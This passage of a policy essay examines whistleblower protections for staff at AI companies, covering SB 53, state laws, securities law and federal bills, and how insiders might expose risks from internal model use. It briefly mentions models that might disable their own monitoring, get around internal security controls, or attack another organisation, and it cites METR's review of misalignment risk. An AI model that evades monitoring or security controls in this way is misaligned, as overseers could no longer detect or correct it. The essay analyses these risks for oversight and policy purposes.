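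The employees added their own judgment, which outsiders would have had trouble learning about from anyone else. Companies publish test results and risk assessments, but none is likely to announce that many of its staff think its best models are too dangerous to release or fear that its executives will choose profit over safety.

### Summaries, incident reports and outside reviews

Officials and researchers now have several other sources of information about internal use. These sources differ in what they reveal, how quickly, and who can check their accuracy.

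| Source | What it can reveal | How soon | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services | The company's view of catastrophic risk from internal use | Usually every three months | State officials, but without the underlying test results |
| Critical safety incident reports | Four kinds of serious event | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | State officials |
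| Company risk reports | The company's case that its risks are acceptable | When the company publishes them | Its technical staff, and any reviewers it invites |
| Outside reviews | Weaknesses in the company's evidence | Often months later | The reviewers, with the access they have |
| Victims | Attacks that reach other organisations | Within days, if they notice | The victims and law enforcement |
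| Subpoenas | Whatever investigators know to ask for | Weeks or months | Investigators and courts |
| Employees | Anything they have seen, including a broken promise | At once, if they choose to report it | Whoever receives the report |

By early December 2026, a large developer on the usual schedule should have sent California about three summaries of risk from internal use. The public can't tell what these contained or whether the state acted on them. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, and say that how incident information is sorted is one of the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Even well-sorted reports contain only what the company has noticed. For example, OpenAI could not have reported the attack on Hugging Face before it understood that its models were responsible.

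The EU's rules also don't require companies to report every serious incident, Herbosch warned. The Next Web questioned whether those rules even cover the model that did most of the work in the July case.

An outside review is the closest substitute for an insider. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

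METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without the review, outsiders would probably have learned this only if an employee had risked their job to leak it. However, the review appeared about three months after the period it assessed, and METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to see the withheld material.

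In the invented case, whether reviewers found the problem would depend on which records they requested. They would find nothing wrong in the company's framework or its summary to the state. But an employee could tell them to ask for last month's changes to the training code and the name of the person who approved each one, and with those records they could discover the missing review in an afternoon.

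These sources therefore now provide some of the information that advocates expected to come from whistleblowers, especially about incidents that a company has logged or that have hurt somebody else. They also make insiders more useful. An engineer who knows that a safeguard is off has only an engineering concern to report, but if the company tells the state that the safeguard is on, the engineer can report a false statement. Reviewers can also corroborate employees' accounts. When insiders told the Financial Times in 2025 that OpenAI had shortened its safety tests, METR, which had worked with OpenAI as an outside tester, supported their account, according to AIWI.

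### Where the 40% figure comes from

Advocates often support their case with evidence from other industries. The 40% figure that Ganz and Koch cite for fraud appears to come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which regularly surveys its members. In the 2016 edition of its *Report to the Nations*, members described 2,410 frauds they had investigated. Tips had exposed 39.1% of these and internal audits 16.5%. In the 2024 edition, the figures were 43% and 14%.

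Not every tip comes from a whistleblower, however, since customers, suppliers and competitors also send them. Employees sent only about half of the tips in both editions. Multiplying that share by the share of frauds exposed by tips suggests that identified employees exposed about 20% of the frauds in the 2016 edition and 22% in the 2024 edition. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because some anonymous tips must also have come from staff.

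The surveys also cover a different kind of wrongdoing: occupational fraud, in which people cheat their own employer through acts such as stealing money or submitting false expenses. The employer is usually the victim, so it has good reason to welcome a tip. But an employee who reports unsafe internal use of models at an AI company may be accusing the employer itself.

Corporate fraud is a closer comparison. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with exposing about 17%, the media and industry regulators with 13% each, auditors with 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission with 7%. Employees were an important source, but so were several other groups, and none exposed close to a majority of the frauds.

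Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. The rewards probably explain much of the gap, though health care also differs from other industries in other ways. SB 53 offers no reward, so 14% is the more sensible starting point for AI.

Employees might account for a larger share of discoveries at AI companies than at the companies in that study, because everyone else finds so little. Large public companies have outside auditors, and investors who profit from finding fraud, but few comparable outsiders examine how AI companies use their models internally.

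Another difference points the opposite way, because fraud usually leaves missing money or false accounts that somebody can find years later, while a company can switch a safety review back on and leave little sign that it was ever off. The comparison supports taking insiders seriously, but it can't show what percentage of AI problems they will reveal.

Aviation is a better guide to dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send roughly 100,000 reports a year to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Insiders can evidently report a lot about hazards when reporting is routine and fairly safe. Staff at AI companies have no comparable system, and most of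 what aviation workers report would be far too minor for SB 53's danger route.

### Failures that leave no public evidence

Any count of known cases leaves out the failures that nobody revealed, so it can make insiders look more or less important than they are. Suppose AI companies had 100 serious internal failures in a year. Twenty affected other organisations, which noticed all of them. The other 80 stayed inside the companies, and employees revealed four of them (5%). The public would know about 24 failures, and employees would have revealed only four of those (17%).

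If only four failures had stayed inside the companies and employees had revealed all of them, the public would again know about 24 failures, four of them from employees. Outsiders could not distinguish this situation from the first, in which employees left 76 failures unreported. Employees can therefore account for a small share of known cases whether they report nearly all internal failures or very few. In both situations, only employees revealed any of the purely internal failures.

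*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected. The estimate comes from comparing the frauds that came to light at former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with those at other companies. When Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the old accounts carefully.

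California's Attorney General could do something similar with the roughly 80 incidents that OpenAI acknowledged, by checking how many of them employees had already reported to the office. If employees had reported four, the reporting rate would be about 5%. Outsiders can't calculate this rate, because employees' reports are confidential and the office's annual summary doesn't have to include it.

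Even that figure would probably be too optimistic for the failures that matter most. OpenAI had recorded these incidents, so at least some of its staff knew about them and could have reported them. If a model disabled its monitoring and nobody noticed, the incident would not be on the list, and no employee would know to report it.

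## Other American protections and proposed changes

California's SB 53 protects only some of the state's employees, and only when they give certain kinds of warnings. New York and Illinois already protect employees who report smaller dangers, and federal securities law protects employees who report that their company has misled investors. Members of Congress have proposed protecting AI workers nationwide, but none of their proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

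### New York and Illinois

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers employees, former employees and many individual contractors in every industry. It protects them when they tell a supervisor or a public body about anything they reasonably believe is illegal, or about a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Unlike SB 53, it doesn't require the danger to threaten more than 50 people. The law could therefore protect a New York employee who warned that an internal model could escape and kill ten people, even if the company had broken no rule.

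The law is less helpful to people who want to stay anonymous, because an employee must generally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, which California does not require. Exceptions include imminent and serious dangers and cases where the employee reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence.

New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law that resembles SB 53, has no whistleblower section. But section 740 already covers violations of any state law, so it will protect employees in New York who report a developer for breaking the RAISE Act once the act takes effect in January 2027.

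According to LawAI, Illinois's general whistleblower law protects any employee in the state who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. An employee who is sincerely mistaken could therefore be protected, whereas California and New York also require the belief to be reasonable.

Illinois also has a frontier AI law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes its transparency rules as substantially identical to California's, but Illinois adds independent audits. Each developer will pay its own auditor, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to give their clients the least trouble. Once the audits begin, an employee who saw a company illegally withhold records from its auditor could report that under the state's general whistleblower law.

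Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) describes California's law as the strongest among the states. That may be true of rules specific to AI, such as the internal reporting channels it requires, but New York and Illinois protect more warnings about danger. Their laws cover fewer staff at frontier developers, however, because most of those staff work in California.

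### When securities law helps

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, protects employees of publicly traded companies in every state when they report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders, certain other kinds of fraud, or a breach of the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules. Staff at Google, Meta and Microsoft have had this protection for years, and Anthropic's staff gained it when the company went public in November 2026.

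The listing helps an Anthropic employee who reports that the company has told investors something false, but it doesn't protect one who reports only that a model is dangerous. Suppose a listed company stated in its annual report that people review every change its models make to training code, after managers had switched off the review. An employee could reasonably call this misleading if investors would consider the review important. Public companies have to describe their main risks to investors, so Anthropic's employees will have more official statements to compare with what they see at work. A false summary sent confidentially to California wouldn't count on its own, because no investor would have read it.

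Sarbanes-Oxley may also protect some outside evaluators. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cite *Lawson v. FMR LLC*, in which the Supreme Court extended the law to employees of a public company's contractors. An employee of a testing firm that Anthropic hires might therefore have a claim if the firm fired them for reporting fraud. A self-employed evaluator would find it harder to bring a claim because the law was written for employees.

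The Commission also pays whistleblowers, generally 10–30% of what it collects in cases with more than $1 million in penalties. By mid-2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to at least 444 people, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). The average is about $5 million each, though a few very large awards raise it. Employees of private companies can use this programme too, since those companies can also mislead investors.

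A public listing gives Anthropic's shares a market price, which makes lost equity easier to value in court. It may also discourage some reports, because a complaint that became public could reduce the value of the employee's shares and their colleagues' shares.

### What Congress has proposed

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Members of the House introduced a companion bill the same month. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress has to pass a defence bill. Also in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

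| | Grassley bill and the defence amendment | House draft |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | A company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security | Unclear |
| Other reports | Violations of federal law; weak security that could let someone steal advanced AI | Violations of federal law |
| People | Current and former employees and independent contractors | The same |
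| Recipients | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues with authority to act | The same |
| Arbitration | An employer cannot require it before the worker seeks relief | The same |
| Remedies | The job back, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs | The same |
| State law | The Grassley bill has no clause displacing it | Suspends state laws on AI model development for three years |
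| Status in early December 2026 | The bill has not passed; Congress was still working on the defence bill | Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of it as a separate bill, without whistleblower protection |

Under the Grassley bill, a worker would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue in federal court if there was no final decision within 180 days. The bill takes its burdens of proof from an aviation law, and they match California's. The bill allows several years to file a lawsuit, but the aviation law's procedure gives workers only 90 days to make the initial complaint. A worker who waited a year to complain might therefore lose the right to sue.

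The House draft is harder to interpret. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the sponsors say the draft protects reports of violations of federal AI law. Bullock objects that this leaves out dangerous but legal practices, and adds little because state laws already protect reports of violations. But the draft also refers to disclosures under the federal civil service law, which protects government employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A private employee could argue that this reference gives them the same protection, but an employer would answer that the civil service law applies only to government staff.

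Bullock says Trahan's office has signalled that it may be willing to fix this. Even without a fix, the draft would add to state law by protecting contractors in California and doubling an employee's back pay.

The draft's effect on state law is also uncertain. It would suspend any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and Bullock notes that no existing federal law uses that phrase to displace state rules. General whistleblower laws would remain in force, including section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, but SB 53's duties might not. Californian employees could probably still report a broken promise about internal use, because the draft would require large developers to follow their safety frameworks under federal law, and section 1102.5 also covers federal violations.

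On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's rules for frontier models as the FRONTIER Act but left out the whistleblower section. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) says employees could report incidents to the Commerce Department under this bill but would have no job protection. This warning is fair for contractors in California and for staff in states with weaker laws, but too pessimistic for Californian employees who report a violation, since they could still use section 1102.5. The bill would also replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, including SB 53's.

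Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill does not appear to have become law since.

### A lower danger threshold

The Grassley bill would protect more reports, because it doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or specify how a model must cause them. It would also let employees report a substantial and specific danger even if their employer had broken no law, which is the feature Bullock and Arnold emphasize most. They argue that the law often lags far behind technologies like AI. Business groups in California had complained that similar wording was subjective. Gitau and colleagues answer that courts have interpreted the phrase for three decades in cases about federal employees.

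Those courts consider how likely, imminent and serious the potential harm is, so the test still excludes remote possibilities. The safety researcher in the invented case knows that a review is missing but hasn't seen the model do anything alarming. That knowledge might not be enough under the federal test either.

The bill's wording is also a problem, because it protects reports about a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, but not reports about the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues warn that a whistleblower would have to establish both, and that an employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. The burden is a little lighter than they suggest, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief. But the wording could leave the earliest warnings unprotected. If a researcher tells a manager about a danger the same day they discover it, the company hasn't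 yet had time to respond inadequately. An employee outside a closed project may also see signs of danger without knowing what the company has done about it. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would solve these problems.

The Grassley bill doesn't cover violations of state law. In the invented case, the company has broken SB 53, so the bill would give the infrastructure engineer no additional protection unless the missing review also posed a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to cover violations of state AI laws and to protect reports to state attorneys general.

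### Evaluators and safety researchers

The hypothetical evaluator would gain a great deal from the Grassley bill, which covers independent contractors. Someone who did the same work for a testing firm might gain much less, because the bill defines an employer as whoever pays the worker, which would not be the AI company. The company could respond to an unwelcome report by ending the firm's access to its models. Some evaluation organisations test models under unpaid partnerships. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

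Sayidali and colleagues add that companies can invoke their terms of service to cut off independent researchers. A company needs to be able to end access for good reasons, for example if a tester publishes instructions for getting around a safeguard. If the usual burden of proof applied, the company could still end access if it showed that it would have done so even if the tester had not made a report.

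The Grassley bill doesn't mention warnings that are part of an employee's job, the "duty speech" that Ganz and Koch want laws to protect. A court would probably read the bill's broad wording to include a safety researcher's routine memo to a manager, but adding a sentence that covers such warnings explicitly would spare the researcher from having to argue the point. This matters especially for internal use, because dangers are often found by the employees assigned to look for them.

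### Money, visas and silencing contracts

Double back pay would help employees survive retaliation, but at AI companies its value depends on whether courts count equity as pay. For Anthropic's median engineer, double pay for a year out of work would be about $1.1 million with equity and roughly $480,000 to $620,000 without it. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law as unsettled and cite *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, in which a court held that stock options are not wages. They propose adding equity to the bill's definition of back pay. Sayidali and colleagues would also explicitly define taking back equity as retaliation.

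Gitau and colleagues propose adding a fine of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $100 million, compared with $10,000 under California's current law. Managers who knowingly retaliated could also go to prison, for up to five years if the employee had reported a substantial and specific danger.

They propose giving foreign staff work permission and a stay of removal from the country for up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending. The employee would have to make a credible case that retaliation had put their immigration status at risk, but wouldn't have to win the complaint first. Someone who might otherwise have 60 days to leave the country would benefit more from this than from damages.

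They also want courts to be able to reinstate a whistleblower while the case continues, as California courts can. The aviation procedure in the Grassley bill already allows the Labor Department to order early reinstatement, but courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce similar orders under Sarbanes-Oxley, so an explicit rule would be useful.

Silencing contracts deter employees who are still deciding whether to report. The Grassley bill would stop a company from enforcing such a contract against a whistleblower, but wouldn't penalise the company for asking staff to sign it. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 goes further by making it illegal to impede reports to the Commission, even if nobody has stayed silent. Sayidali and colleagues want a similar rule for AI. They report that the Commission brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024,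 including one with an $18 million penalty. They also concede that companies keep writing these agreements, so an AI version of the rule would probably reduce the problem without ending it.

### Recipients who understand the report

The Grassley bill would protect an employee who wrote to any member of Congress, but few congressional offices could judge whether a missing review of training code was dangerous. The bill creates no specialist office to receive reports. LawAI recommends creating one, or a hotline, preferably at an agency that already handles sensitive information about AI security. Ganz and Koch want agencies that receive reports to have technical experts, acknowledge reports by a deadline, and publish how many they receive and what happens to them. These changes would improve the response to reports and might encourage employees to come forward if they now expect officials to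 ignore them.

The House draft would partly achieve this by authorising $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, and by letting the center pay technical experts more than the usual government scale.

According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's use inside its developer after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. California's authorities have no clear power to do this when a company hasn't broken the law. But the bill gives the office that would receive reports no money and no power to demand documents, so the office would have to rely heavily on insiders, whom the bill doesn't protect.

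### Trade secrets and unfounded reports

Like SB 53, the Grassley bill protects reports only to the government and to certain people inside the company, which limits the risk that insiders will pass trade secrets to competitors. But an employee who reported a lawful danger might keep their job and still be sued over the secrets they disclosed, because federal immunity from trade-secret claims covers only reports of suspected violations of law. Ganz and Koch would extend immunity to every protected disclosure. The case for this is strong for disclosures to an office that can store the information securely, but weaker for disclosures to whichever congressional office happens to receive them.

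The trade-secret objection is strongest against protecting public disclosures. Gitau and colleagues would protect an employee who went public after other channels had failed, or when the danger was imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch helped write that proposal, but in their own guide, published the same month, they decided not to recommend it because it would be unprecedented in the United States. A confidential office that had to respond by a deadline would give employees much of the benefit with less risk to secrets.

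Companies may also fear that a lower threshold will produce many mistaken reports. The Grassley bill requires a reasonable belief, and Bullock and Arnold expect it to exclude highly speculative fears about the future. They also emphasise that the bill only requires companies not to retaliate.

Somebody would still have to check the reports. Suppose an office received 200 a year, ten of which described a real danger. If each of the 200 took two days to assess, the work would take 400 working days a year, or about two full-time staff. That cost seems small compared with the harm from missing even one serious failure, but the office would need a budget for the staff.

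Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025) raises a different objection, that lawmakers are empowering whistleblowers instead of regulating the technology. In the invented case, the infrastructure engineer can report the missing review as a violation only because SB 53 made the company's promise binding, which partly supports the objection. But regulation doesn't make insiders unnecessary. Bullock and Arnold point out that whistleblowers remain a valuable source of information even in securities trading, which the government regulates thoroughly.

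### Changes that would help with internal use

A lower danger threshold for protected reports would help more with internal models than with public ones, because companies have fewer legal duties covering internal models, which leaves employees fewer violations to report. Protection for evaluators with access to unreleased systems would also help more with internal models. Better equity and visa remedies would help staff who work on public products as much as those who work on internal models.

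The Grassley bill's protection for reports of weak security would be particularly useful. An employee could report any lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, without having to show that anyone would be hurt. Unreleased models are an obvious target for thieves, and the engineers who help run them often have no safety duties. Under SB 53, such an engineer would need to find a violation of law to be protected.

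*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) lists changes that OpenAI requested in August to strengthen SB 53, none of which concerns whistleblowers. OpenAI proposed monitoring models during training and evaluation. This would bring more internal activity under the law, but only conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The invented company's model changes only its developer's own code, so the missing review wouldn't count. OpenAI also asked for stronger measures to stop models from getting around internal security controls, which could cover some failures that never reach another company.

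None of these proposals would give employees access to a closed project. New York's danger threshold, double back pay and an expert hotline could help someone who knows that the review is off, but not an engineer whom the company hasn't cleared for the project. To create more witnesses, lawmakers would have to regulate access, for example by requiring companies to let some staff outside each project inspect its safety records.
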